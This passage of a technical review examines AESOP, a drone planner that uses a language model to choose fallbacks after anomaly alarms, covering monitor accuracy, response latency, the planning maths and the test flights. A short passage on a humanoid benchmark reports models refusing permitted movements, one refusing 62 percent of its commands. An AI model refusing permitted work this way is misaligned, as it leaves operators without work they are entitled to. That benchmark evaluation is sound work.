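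| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 52% | 46% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Llama 2, the only model in this comparison small enough to run on a robot, did little better than random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught every danger in the warehouse, but it also chose a fallback for 73 percent of the harmless anomalies. A monitor that always chose a fallback would catch every danger too, so neither the rate of missed dangers nor the rate of false alarms is enough on its own to judge a monitor.

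Sinha and colleagues write that chain of thought improves accuracy and reduces needless fallbacks. On the aircraft scenes, accuracy rose, but needless fallbacks fell only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 54 to 28 percent, and that model also caught fewer dangers. GPT-4's needless fallbacks rose from 6 to 10 percent, but the share of dangers it missed fell from 35 to 11 percent, which is a good trade for a passenger aircraft.

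These figures don't measure whether a model picks the right fallback, because the test treated all the fallbacks as one answer. A model that always chose an unsafe fallback could still have scored perfectly on the dangerous scenes. The quadrotor flights tested the choice between the blue box and the holding zone in only a few scenarios, and the model chose correctly. Sinha and colleagues say the correctness of the chosen fallback needs further analysis.

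The accuracy figure also depends on the mix of anomalies in the test. The reported rates imply that about half were dangerous. In service, a detector that raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar will probably flag many more harmless things than dangerous ones, so the model's accuracy would depend mostly on how often it chooses a needless fallback.

### Tests of newer models

The closest match to the landing problem is *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), in which a model chose a surface for a drone that had to land suddenly. A landing counted as successful if the surface was flat, free of people and objects, and away from traffic, edges and water. GPT-5 consistently chose empty rooftops and made no errors. GPT-5-mini succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, with occasional failures near piers, and an even smaller version did worse. The researchers created situations with an obvious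 safe place to land, and they describe such settings as only a first step.

Models did worse when several options looked reasonable. Michelson and colleagues took their questions from UAVBench, a public benchmark with seven options per question. One question describes a fixed-wing drone searching a grid near an airport in a crosswind, with unreliable satellite positioning and 30 percent of its battery in reserve. Some options break the stated height limits. Others, such as returning at once, are plausible but marked wrong. The correct answer in the key is to descend to 60 metres and adjust the spacing of the grid. Michelson and colleagues calculated overall scores from the benchmark's published results. GPT-5 Chat scored 80.2 percent, no better than the older ChatGPT-4o at 80.4 percent, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 83.6 percent. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough for a robot, scored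 62 percent. The scores measure agreement with an answer key, not flight outcomes, and some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

Michelson and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of text, which removes the need for a parser. The best of these, H2O Lightning 4B, has about 4 billion parameters and scored 77.7 percent, slightly above the benchmark's published score for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probabilities would allow finer rules, such as letting the robot continue only if the probability that the anomaly is harmless exceeds 0.95. Such a rule works only if the probabilities match how often the model is right, and Michelson and colleagues warn against assuming that they do.

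The humanoid benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues is a simpler test, in which each model's instructions included five numerical rules. For example, the robot had to stop if a person came within half a metre, and could move at no more than 30 percent of full speed if a person was within one metre. A few lines of code could enforce these rules perfectly, and the researchers chose them as a minimum that a model should meet before anyone relies on it for subtler judgements. Each model received 500 text commands, with simulated sensor readings and the full conversation history. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times and GPT-4o-mini 19 times. An open model, qwen3:8b, running on the researchers' own graphics card, broke them 156 times.

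The models were also often too cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused to move when the rules allowed slow movement. In a physics simulation, a larger local model, qwen3:30b, committed no violations but refused 62 percent of its commands outright. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed no dangers in the warehouse but triggered many needless fallbacks.

The robot has to describe the scene correctly before it can make any of these judgements. *Drone-PUR* (2026) tested current VLMs on multiple-choice questions about drone images. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest overall among the general-purpose models, at 66.1 percent, while models that received the questions without the images averaged 30.2 percent. The questions don't concern safety decisions, but a model that gets a third of them wrong could easily miss something on a landing pad. AESOP's written scenes avoided this problem because every description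 was correct.

### The price of a better answer

With chain of thought, GPT-4 was 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo in AESOP's aircraft test, but it took almost 16 seconds longer to respond on average. GPT-4 would have been quicker answering directly, but it missed more than a third of the dangers that way, and Sinha and colleagues give no timing for its direct answers.

The real quadrotor used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the simulations, the planner allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. Sinha and colleagues took this figure from another group's experience querying GPT-4 with conversational prompts. It is less than half the average response time they measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about a twelfth of the average for GPT-4. AESOP's experiments therefore never showed an answer as accurate as GPT-4's arriving within the time the simulated drone had.

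Newer models have reduced this trade-off but not removed it. On 40 harbour scenes, Christensen and colleagues found that models answering in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. That speed is useful for a boat that can hold its position, but ten seconds is a long time for a drone. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the small model Moondream 2 averaged about 0.7 seconds, while the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision performed best but took 4 to 7 seconds. In the humanoid benchmark, the fastest model was the one with 156 violations.

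### Where the seconds go

The total delay is roughly a sum of separate waits:

$$L \approx t_{\text{scene}} + t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{queue}} + \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{in}}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{scene}}$ is the time to prepare the scene description, $t_{\text{network}}$ is the time data take to travel to a remote server and back, and $t_{\text{queue}}$ is the wait for that server to become free. The model then processes a prompt of $n_{\text{in}}$ tokens at $r_{\text{in}}$ tokens per second and generates an answer of $n_{\text{out}}$ tokens at $r_{\text{out}}$ tokens per second. A model on the robot has no network delay, but it usually processes and generates tokens much more slowly.

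*LocalNav* (Baumann, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the last two terms. Its tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, to find objects in a building. The model ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, the same type of onboard computer as in AESOP's quadrotor tests. It read the average prompt of 2,747 tokens in 2.2 seconds, at 1,271 tokens per second, and wrote the average answer of 487 tokens in 27 seconds, at 18 tokens per second. Writing the answer took about twelve times as long as reading the prompt, even though the prompt was more than five times as long. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (2026) similarly found that generating text took over 85 percent of the total time.

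A language model reads its prompt quickly because the whole prompt is available at once, so the processor can work on many tokens in parallel. Writing is slower because the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, and most of the wait is for memory rather than arithmetic. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, timed both steps with OpenVLA, a model of about 7 billion parameters that writes robot movements as tokens. On a desktop graphics card, reading the prompt took 43.5 milliseconds, and the six generation passes that followed took 140.9 milliseconds, or 67 percent of the total time.

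Computers built for robots generate written reasoning slowly because they must fetch the model from memory for each token, and their memory is slow. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists a memory speed of 1,792 gigabytes per second for an RTX 5090 graphics card and 273 for the Jetson AGX Thor, a newer robot computer, although the Thor has the higher listed arithmetic speed. An 8-billion-parameter model that uses two bytes per parameter occupies 16 gigabytes. Fetching it once takes at least 9 milliseconds on the graphics card and 59 milliseconds on the Thor. A 200-token answer would therefore take at least 1.8 seconds on the card and nearly 12 on the Thor, not counting the time to read the prompt.

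When a model writes only one token, most of its response time is spent processing the input. The small drone model in *LiteVLA-H* (2026) produced a one-token command in 51 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, including 48 milliseconds to process the image and prompt. Even a one-letter answer can be slow. On a weaker robotics board, the models that Michelson and colleagues tested took roughly 4 to 17 seconds per question while writing at most 16 tokens, so most of that time was presumably spent processing the input.

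Differences in answer length also explain much of the variation in latency between calls. *DynaHMRC* (2026) reports timings for Qwen3-4B on a Jetson AGX Orin in a system that lets several robots divide up a task. The model ran at a nearly constant 25.5 to 27.6 tokens per second, but its answers ranged from 178 to 512 tokens, so latency ranged from 6.5 to 20.1 seconds. Generating the longest answer at the lowest speed would take 20.1 seconds, which matches the maximum reported. Limiting the number of tokens an onboard model can generate therefore nearly limits its response time.

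Response times are harder to predict for cloud services because customers can't see much of the processing. Some models, for example, generate hidden reasoning. In LocalNav, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 206 visible tokens per answer, fewer than either of the other two cloud models, but that count excludes hidden reasoning tokens. Its queries took 10.9 seconds on average.

Responses can slow down as a conversation gets longer, because the history adds to the prompt. In the humanoid benchmark, the software sent the whole conversation history with every request. During one early run with a Claude model, the median time per command rose from 17.6 seconds near the start to 85.0 seconds near the end. That run did not use prompt caching, in which the provider saves and reuses its processing of repeated text. With caching, the median for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.9 seconds. AESOP sends a fresh prompt after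 each alarm, so its delay shouldn't grow during a mission unless an engineer adds a history of earlier events.

A model that can call tools may also fail to finish. In an early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash issued the stop command hundreds of times without producing a final answer, and Bajrami and colleagues then capped it at 20 tool calls per operator command. AESOP avoids this failure because it prompts its model for one answer and provides no tools.

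### Measured times since 2024

The table gives the time from the request to a usable answer. The tasks differ, so the times don't show which model is fastest.

| Model | Where it ran | Typical time | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CoT | Cloud | Mean 3.1 s | 95th percentile 4.3 s | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-4, CoT | Cloud | Mean 18.9 s | Standard deviation 3.9 s | Sinha and colleagues |
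| GPT-4o | Cloud | Mean 6.1 s | – | *DynaHMRC* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cloud | Median 4.4 s | 95th percentile 13.0 s | Bajrami and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cloud | Median 4.9 s | 95th percentile 9.9 s | Bajrami and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cloud | Median 5.9 s | 95th percentile 8.5 s | Bajrami and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cloud | Median 9.5 s | Standard deviation 5.7 s | Baumann and colleagues |
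| qwen3:8b | Desktop graphics card | Median 1.3 s | 95th percentile 1.7 s | Bajrami and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Desktop graphics card | Mean 4.2 s | – | *DynaHMRC* |
| Qwen3-4B | Jetson AGX Orin | Mean 12.4 s | 6.5 to 20.1 s | *DynaHMRC* |

The humanoid figures are from runs in which each model received the full conversation history. They cover all the time between one operator command and the next, including several tool calls and any wait caused by the provider's usage limits, so a single AESOP query to the same model might be quicker. Shortening the history reduced the median to 3.7 seconds for GPT-4o-mini and 4.5 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

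Over two years, the models' answers have improved more than their response times. The cloud models of 2025 and 2026 in the table are faster than GPT-4 was with chain of thought, but none has a typical response time below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3.1 seconds. Current small models that run on the robot's own computer and write out their reasoning take longer than most of the cloud models. Baumann and colleagues' model originally took about 29 seconds per query, and about 7 after they trained it to write less and compressed it.

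A published token rate is a poor substitute for such measurements. The compressed model in LocalNav wrote 40.3 tokens per second and its answers averaged 203 tokens, which suggests a wait of 5 seconds. The measured time was about 7.2 seconds per query, because the token rate excludes the time spent reading the prompt. Calculations from hardware specifications can be further off. The lunar rover paper calculated a minimum of 108 milliseconds for its model on an RTX 5090 but measured a median of 225 milliseconds on the same card. Its figure of 340 milliseconds for the Jetson AGX Thor is also a calculated minimum, so the actual wait on a rover might be considerably longer.

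### Why the slowest answers matter most

An average delay is useful for estimating cost, but it doesn't show whether a robot will get each answer before its deadline. Median delays can be misleading too. In the humanoid benchmark, GPT-4o-mini had a lower median than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its 95th percentile was 13.0 seconds, compared with 8.5 for Gemini. At the 2.5 metres per second of AESOP's simulated quadrotor, a drone using GPT-4o-mini would fly more than 32 metres before getting an answer to one command in twenty.

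To account for slow answers, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo using the quadrotor's prompt. The delays formed two clusters with a few outliers, and the team set the latency bound $K$ at the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds. No answer exceeded this bound during the flights, but by definition about 25 of the 500 test queries did. If delays are independent and follow the same distribution in service, the chance that at least one of twenty answers exceeds the bound is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

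A stricter bound requires much more data. Only about five of 500 queries lie beyond the 99th percentile, so a second batch could give a noticeably different value for that percentile. The queries also came from one prompt and one cluttered room. With chain of thought, the model assesses the objects in turn, so a crowded scene is likely to produce a longer answer. Responses may be slowest in the robot's most complicated surroundings, and a test in a simple room would not reveal this.

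Networks also add occasional long delays. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), robots could send their planning to a nearby computer over a fast wired network. The median network round trip was 9 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 41 milliseconds. Even in this favourable setting, 0.4 percent of decisions timed out. A drone that reaches a distant data centre over a mobile connection would probably have longer delays and more frequent timeouts.

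*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) treats a slow answer as a delayed signal and a failed request as a lost packet, similar to problems that control engineers have long dealt with in networks. After a failed request, the robot keeps its previous instruction. In either case, the robot acts on old information. If an answer takes $L$ seconds, it describes the scene as it was $L$ seconds earlier, and the other quadrotor may have left the red box by the time it arrives. The planner can still choose a path that keeps the fallbacks within reach until the answer arrives.

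## How can a robot keep its options open while it waits?

A vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it drives on for 3.1 seconds before braking, the average time GPT-3.5 Turbo took to answer in the AESOP tests, it needs 41 metres. If it drives on for GPT-4's average of 18.9 seconds, it needs 199 metres. For a speed $v$, a braking rate $a$ and a delay $L$, the distance is

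$$d = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a slow model, nearly all of this distance comes from the delay, so better brakes barely help. Doubling the braking rate would only shorten the 199 metres to 194.

The same formula gives the highest speed at which a robot can travel while waiting for an answer and still stop in time. If it notices a problem 50 metres ahead and brakes immediately, the limit is 22 m/s. If it drives on for 3.1 seconds first, the limit falls to 11.7 m/s, and after 18.9 seconds it falls to 2.6 m/s, a jogging pace. These limits apply to a robot that doesn't react to the alarm until the answer arrives.

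### Carry on, stop or stay within reach

A robot can reasonably carry on while it waits if a fast planner can prevent accidents without the language model's help. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a robot in a city computes several candidate paths 5 to 20 times a second. The planner is trained to propose only paths that the robot can follow and that avoid nearby obstacles. A VLM receives a camera image with the candidates drawn on it and returns its judgement one to two seconds later. The candidates have changed by then, so the software compares the new paths with the VLM's advice and gives the advice less weight as it ages. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) describes a controller that normally follows a locally computed path and switches to one from a cloud model in difficult situations. The controller keeps a minimum distance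 from obstacles on either path.

Neither arrangement is enough when the landing pad is on fire. A planner that only avoids obstacles may treat the pad as a good place to land because it is flat and clear. A drone that carries on could land before the language model has finished reasoning about the fire.

The robot could stop at once instead. The robots in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* brake whenever no planned action passes their safety checks. Engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot may operate. If stopping doesn't resolve the problem, the robot backs up to its last acceptable position, then replans with more candidates, and finally asks a human to take over.

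If a vehicle accelerates as hard as it brakes and comes to rest before the language model answers, each harmless alarm delays it by exactly the model's latency, which is 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 with GPT-4. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* warns that a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful, and asks researchers to report how often their robots resort to fallbacks as well as how often they collide. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, and a hovering quadrotor drains its battery.

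AESOP moves the robot so that every fallback the language model might choose is still reachable when the answer arrives, rather than always carrying on or always stopping. In a simplified example, a drone has to land within 4 seconds and can fly at 2 m/s in any direction. One pad is 4 metres to its left and another is 6 metres to its right, so it could reach either if it left now. The language model needs 1.5 seconds to choose between them, which leaves 2.5 seconds of flight, or 5 metres. If the drone hovers while it waits, the right-hand pad is a metre too far away. If it heads for the left-hand pad, the right-hand pad is even further away. But if it drifts 1 metre to the right during the wait, both pads are 5 metres away and it can still reach either.

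Now suppose the model takes 2 seconds to answer. The drone can fly only 4 metres after the answer. The pads are 10 metres apart, so no position is within 4 metres of both, and the drone has to give up one pad before the model has identified which is safe.

### Earlier planners with an escape route

Well before engineers put language models on robots, they were building car controllers that kept an escape route open. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) designed a controller that computes two trajectories at every step, one for the normal task and one for a particular emergency. They tested it on an automated research vehicle approaching a left turn that might be icy. The vehicle deviated from its prescribed path to take the turn more conservatively, so the consequences were much milder when there was ice.

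Other planners prepare for several possible futures with a tree of trajectories. In *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024), each branch corresponds to a different way the surrounding vehicles might behave, and all branches begin with the same commands. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the first commands are shared because the controller cannot know at the start which case will occur. If the branches differed from the start, the car would have to pick one before it could tell which to follow. AESOP uses the same structure, but its branches correspond to the fallbacks that the language model might select.

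AESOP's closest predecessor is Fallback-Safe MPC, a 2023 planner for robots whose learned vision may fail. At every step, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that ends in a recovery region and doesn't rely on the vision system. The planner also allows for wind and for small errors in the robot's estimated position. It computes the set of all states the robot might be in at each future step, rather than a single path, and requires the last set to lie entirely inside the recovery region.

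The normal plan and the fallback plan must start with the same command. The robot carries out only that command before planning again, so it is still on the fallback plan afterward. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the stored fallback plan.

Sinha and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated drone that had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road, and could land safely on either side. At first, the drone stayed able to land on the near side. It slowed as it approached the strip and crossed only once the planner had found a fallback that ended on the far side. A comparison planner that planned a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed crash-landed in the strip.

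The 2023 work also bounded the risk that the monitor would miss a failure. The researchers calibrated the alarm on $n$ recorded perception failures and proved that the robot would respect its limits for a whole run with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $\delta$ is a risk level that the engineer chooses. With 99 recorded failures and $\delta = 0.04$, for example, the probability is at least 95 percent. The bound holds if the conditions in service match those of the calibration runs, and it weakens as they diverge. AESOP has no comparable bound on missed anomalies, because its guarantee starts when the alarm sounds.

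### One normal plan and several recovery plans

AESOP extends the 2023 planner from one fallback at a time to several, and adds the time the language model needs to choose between them. At each control step, it computes one normal plan, numbered 0, and one recovery plan for each fallback on a shortlist $\mathcal{Y}$. Each plan $i$ consists of commands $u^i_0, u^i_1, \dots$ and the states $x^i_0, x^i_1, \dots$ that they produce. Slightly simplified, the planner solves this problem:

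$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & C(x^0, u^0) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x^i_0 = x_t, \quad x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k) && \text{for every plan } i \\
& x^i_k \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u^i_k \in \mathcal{U} && \text{for every plan } i \\
& x^i_{T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^i_R && \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{Y} \\
& u^i_0 = u^0_0 && \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{Y} \\
& u^i_k = u^j_k \ \text{ for } k < K && \text{for all } i, j \in \mathcal{Y}
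\end{aligned}
$$

The cost $C$ depends only on the normal plan and measures progress on the task, for example by the remaining distance to the landing pad. The recovery plans have to exist but don't have to be efficient.

The first two constraints make the plans physically possible. Every plan starts at the robot's present state $x_t$ and follows the motion model $f$, which predicts each state from the previous state and command. The states must stay in a permitted set $\mathcal{X}$, which excludes known obstacles, for example, and the commands must stay in $\mathcal{U}$, the set of commands the motors can carry out. The third constraint requires each recovery plan to reach its own recovery region $\mathcal{X}^i_R$ by the end of the planning horizon, after $T+1$ steps.

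The last two constraints keep the robot's options open. The normal plan shares its first command with all the recovery plans, as in Fallback-Safe MPC, so the next move is always compatible with recovery. The recovery plans must also be identical for their first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the latency bound. The robot can therefore follow these shared steps while the language model is still selecting a fallback.

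In Sinha and colleagues' simulations, each step lasted 0.1 seconds, the horizon was 4 seconds and $K$ was 1.5 seconds. The recovery plans therefore shared their first 15 commands and then had about 2.5 seconds to reach their separate landing sites. During the shared part, the drone descended and slowed down. It slowed because a slower drone can still turn towards any of its landing sites when the answer arrives, not because the researchers programmed it to slow down after an alarm.

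These constraints also apply before any alarm, because the robot must always allow for an alarm at the next step and an answer that takes the full $K$ steps. The normal plan shares only one command with the recovery plans and can head for the goal after that, so the effect on an uneventful flight can be small. In one simulated flight without an alarm, the drone reached its goal with little interference.

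Before solving the problem, the planner has to decide which fallbacks go on the shortlist. The simulated drone had four landing sites, and the researchers solved the problem separately for different combinations of at least two sites, then used the best-scoring valid plan. This took about 23 milliseconds per step on the type of computer the quadrotor carries. Four sites allow 11 such combinations, but ten would allow 1,013, so a longer list would need another method. Sinha and colleagues mention mixed-integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices within a single optimisation.

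The language model can choose only from the shortlisted sites, which are the ones that interfere least with the task and may not be the safest after an alarm. A drone flying towards a rooftop might keep the roofs on either side reachable and drop a field further back. If smoke then covers all three roofs, the language model can no longer choose the field.

### From the alarm to the recovery region

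AESOP's algorithm has three modes. In normal flight, the planner picks a shortlist, solves the problem above and sends the first command to the motors. The fast detector checks the current observation at each step. If it raises an alarm, the software records the time and sends the observation and the current shortlist to the language model.

While the robot waits, the planner keeps solving the problem at every step, but the shortlist stays as it was when the alarm sounded, so the planner can't swap one landing site for another before the model responds. The common stretch and the planning horizon also shrink by one step each time. In the simulated flights, half a second after an alarm, the recovery plans had to match for only 1 more second and reach their regions within the next 3.5 seconds.

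If the horizon stayed at 4 seconds, each new plan could put the landing 4 seconds away, and the drone might never land. If the common stretch stayed at 1.5 seconds, the planner would have to allow for another full wait at every step, and there might be no path that allowed for it.

When the answer arrives, the robot leaves the waiting mode. If the model has chosen a fallback, the planner solves for that one alone. The robot no longer has to follow the common stretch, so an earlier answer gives it more freedom. The horizon keeps shrinking until the robot is inside the recovery region. If the answer is zero, the robot returns to normal flight and the planner picks a new shortlist.

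The published algorithm checks the detector only in normal flight. If a second anomaly appears during the wait, such as a person walking onto the blue box, the algorithm doesn't send a new query or update the old one. The planner would still avoid the person if its list of obstacles included people, but the language model would base its choice on a description in which the box was empty.

### What the theorem guarantees

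Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this algorithm. Suppose the planning problem has a solution at the start for at least one shortlist. Then the robot never breaks its limits on states and commands, and at every moment there is at least one fallback it can still carry out. If the detector raises an alarm at time $t_{\text{anom}}$ and the language model chooses fallback $y$, then

$$x_t \in \mathcal{X}^y_R \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_{\text{anom}} + T + 1$$

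so the robot is in the chosen region by step $T+1$ after the alarm and stays there. In the simulated flights, that was 4.1 seconds.

The proof relies on recursive feasibility, a standard argument in MPC. If the controller has a valid plan now, it can use the rest of that plan to build a valid one for the next step, so it will always have a valid plan.

During normal flight, a valid recovery plan has the same first command as the normal plan. Once the robot carries out that command, the rest of the recovery plan starts from the robot's current state. What remains is one step shorter than the new horizon, but it ends in a recovery region, where by definition some command keeps the robot inside. Adding that command makes the plan long enough. The robot therefore has a valid recovery plan at the next step, and the normal plan can copy it if there is nothing better.

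This argument works for one fallback but not for several together. If two recovery plans share 15 commands, only 14 of those remain after one step, but the new problem again requires 15, and there may be no pair of plans that meets this requirement. A single recovery plan doesn't have to share commands with another, so it avoids this difficulty. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least one fallback remains reachable in normal flight, but not that all of them do.

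During the wait, each step the robot takes uses up one step of every plan, and the planner shortens the common stretch and the horizon by the same amount. The rest of each old plan therefore remains valid without changes. Every fallback on the shortlist stays reachable until the answer arrives, and a plan already exists for whichever one the model picks.

If the model answers zero, the planner again needs a full-length stretch of commands that the plans share. According to the published proof, the whole shortlist remains available at this point, but this doesn't follow in general, because the old plans may share only a few remaining commands. The proof does guarantee one fallback, which is enough to establish the theorem.

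The guarantee depends on five assumptions. Two of them are that the robot's motion model is correct and that its estimate of its own state is exact. Fallback-Safe MPC allowed for wind and small estimation errors, but AESOP's equations leave both out. An engineer could probably add them back with the same mathematics, but the resulting plans would be more cautious.

The robot must also be able to stay in each recovery region indefinitely. A landed drone can easily do this, but a drone hovering in a holding zone meets the requirement only in a model that ignores the battery.

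The guarantee holds only if a solution exists at the start and the language model answers within $K$ steps. A drone that took off from a ship would have no guarantee if there were no landing site it could reach within its planning horizon. In the hardware tests, about 95 percent of the timed queries returned within $K$ steps.

Even when all five assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the robot reaches the region the model chose, not that the choice was right. If the model chooses a burning roof, AESOP still flies the drone there on time and within the limits of its motors. The route can also be dangerous. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, object that engineers define AESOP's fallback locations by hand and that the planner ignores semantic hazards on the way to them. In their simulated city, a planner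 based on AESOP produced paths that went close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. This planner used landing sites suggested by a VLM instead of AESOP's fixed ones, but it would ignore the same kinds of hazards on the way to a fixed site because it can represent a hazard only as an obstacle.

### Five hundred simulated flights

Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated flights. A quadrotor started from rest at a random point in a small area and flew towards a goal at no more than 1.5 m/s along each axis. It could divert to either of two grassy fields near the start of its route, or to a rooftop or a car park about 5 metres further on. A dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time between 1 and 4 seconds into the flight. All three planners used the same kind of detector and language-model reasoner. A flight counted as a success only if the quadrotor reached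 the landing site the model had chosen.

| Planner | Prepares fallbacks before the alarm | Allows for the model's latency | Reached the chosen site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive MPC | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, adapted | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The naive planner continued towards the goal until the model answered, and only then searched for a route to the chosen site. In one example, the alarm sounded 3 seconds into the flight, and 1.5 seconds later the model chose a grassy field. The drone could no longer reach the field and crash-landed in an unsafe area.

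Fallback-Safe MPC had a fallback ready at every moment, but it did only slightly better because it didn't keep the same fallbacks ready. When the alarm sounded in the same example, its recovery plans led to the grassy fields. The drone kept flying while the model was deciding, and at its top speed it could travel more than 2 metres along its route in that time. Just before the model answered, the planner switched to the rooftop and the car park, which were now easier to reach. The model then chose a field, which the drone no longer had a plan to reach. The simulated drone that crossed a road in the 2023 work had switched landing sites similarly, but this was harmless because no one was choosing between them.

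The 23 percent figure comes from a somewhat unfair test of the 2023 planner, which was designed to start the fallback as soon as the alarm sounds. For the comparison, the researchers made it continue normal flight while it waited for the language model. The original would probably have landed most of these drones safely at whichever site it had ready. But it would also have abandoned the delivery every time something harmless set off the alarm, which is the problem the language model is meant to solve.

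The scoring also treats all failures alike, so a drone that landed safely at the wrong site would count the same as one that crashed. Sinha and colleagues show example crashes for both comparison planners but don't report how many failures were crashes. They also didn't test a planner that hovers until the answer arrives. A hovering quadrotor would keep many of its landing sites reachable, so this comparison would show how much AESOP gains from planning the wait instead of hovering.

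The theorem predicts AESOP's perfect score, because the researchers assumed that the model would take at most 1.5 seconds, set $K$ to 1.5 seconds, and kept the simulated delay within that bound. The flights therefore show that the software works as the theorem predicts, and that ignoring a delay as short as 1.5 seconds ruins most recoveries. They don't show how AESOP performs with a late answer, a gust of wind or a wrong position estimate.

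### The test on a real quadrotor

The hardware test used a real language model, so the drone had to plan for a real delay. Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries and set $K$ to the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds. They extended the planning horizon to 10 seconds so that the drone could reliably reach the blue box or the holding zone after a 4.3-second wait. With steps of 0.05 seconds, each plan covered 200 steps, and the two recovery plans had to agree for the first 86.

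The planner kept the drone below 1 m/s and inside a fenced volume of the room. Cameras around the room tracked the drone, so it didn't have to estimate its position from its own camera. The planner used a simple model in which it commanded accelerations directly, and standard autopilot software turned the planned positions into motor commands. A person flew the take-off before the planner took over.

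In the nominal scenario, the drone flew over the clutter and landed on the red box without an alarm. When another quadrotor was already on the red box, the detector raised an alarm, and the drone pulled back towards the recovery regions while it waited for the language model's answer. It then went to the blue box. When both boxes were occupied, the drone pulled back in the same way but ended up in the holding zone. Its movement during the wait was the same in both cases because the planner forced the two recovery plans to be identical until the answer arrived. After the alarm about the keyboard, the drone slowed down until the answer arrived and then sped up again towards the red box.

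When landing on the blue box, the drone made a small jump upwards before it touched down. The planner's motion model left out ground effect, the extra lift a rotor gets close to a surface, and the tracking cameras had a blind spot just above the box. The motion model was therefore wrong and the robot briefly didn't know its exact state, so the theorem no longer applied. The drone still landed, which suggests that replanning many times a second gives some tolerance of small errors. A heavier aircraft landing in wind would need a planner that allows for such errors explicitly.

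Sinha and colleagues describe these flights scenario by scenario and give no success rate. The flights show that the parts can work together on a real machine, with the language model running in a data centre. But the drone flew at less than 1 m/s, so it could travel at most 4.3 metres during the longest wait the planner allowed for. The flights are therefore little evidence of how the method would work on a delivery drone flying ten times as fast.

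### What the caution costs

AESOP usually slows the robot down after each alarm, but Sinha and colleagues don't report how much time or battery this uses. In the worst case, the robot has to stand still to keep its fallbacks reachable, and a harmless alarm delays it about as much as stopping immediately would. The delay is shorter if the fallbacks lie along the robot's normal route, because the robot can make progress while it waits.

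*Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) tested a related design in a simulated car on a motorway. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, picked one of several predicted futures in advance, and the car reused that choice for a set time as long as simple checks on the gap ahead and the time to collision still passed. The car's average speed fell from 73.4 to 67.1 km/h when the reuse period was lengthened from 1 second to 8, and to 50.0 km/h at 12 seconds. There were no collisions at any setting, but with only ten short runs at each, the true collision-free rate could be as low as 72 percent. The car did not hold fallbacks open as AESOP does, so these figures can't be used to predict how much speed a drone would lose. They suggest, however, that covering a long latency may reduce speed far more than covering a short one.

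Keeping its options open also limits where a robot can go. After a full wait, the hardware quadrotor had 5.7 seconds of its 10-second horizon left, so at 1 m/s every landing site on the shortlist had to be within 5.7 metres of the point where the plans separated. With the same settings, a drone flying at 10 m/s would need its sites within 57 metres, and in practice closer, because it also has to turn and slow down. It might find such sites over a suburb with many lawns, but not over a lake. A 60-second horizon would extend the range to more than 500 metres, but each plan would have 1,200 steps instead of 200, and the planner would have to recompute every plan at each control step.

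The conflict is sharpest for robots that must fly fast near obstacles. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) considers a quadrotor that must fly around an obstacle of uncertain size as quickly as possible. The fastest paths run closest to the obstacle, and a path planned for too small an obstacle ends in a collision. The quadrotor's recovery mode assumes the largest possible obstacle and follows a wide bypass around it. Like AESOP's recovery plans, the bypass lets the robot try the fast path as long as it can still switch to the safe one.

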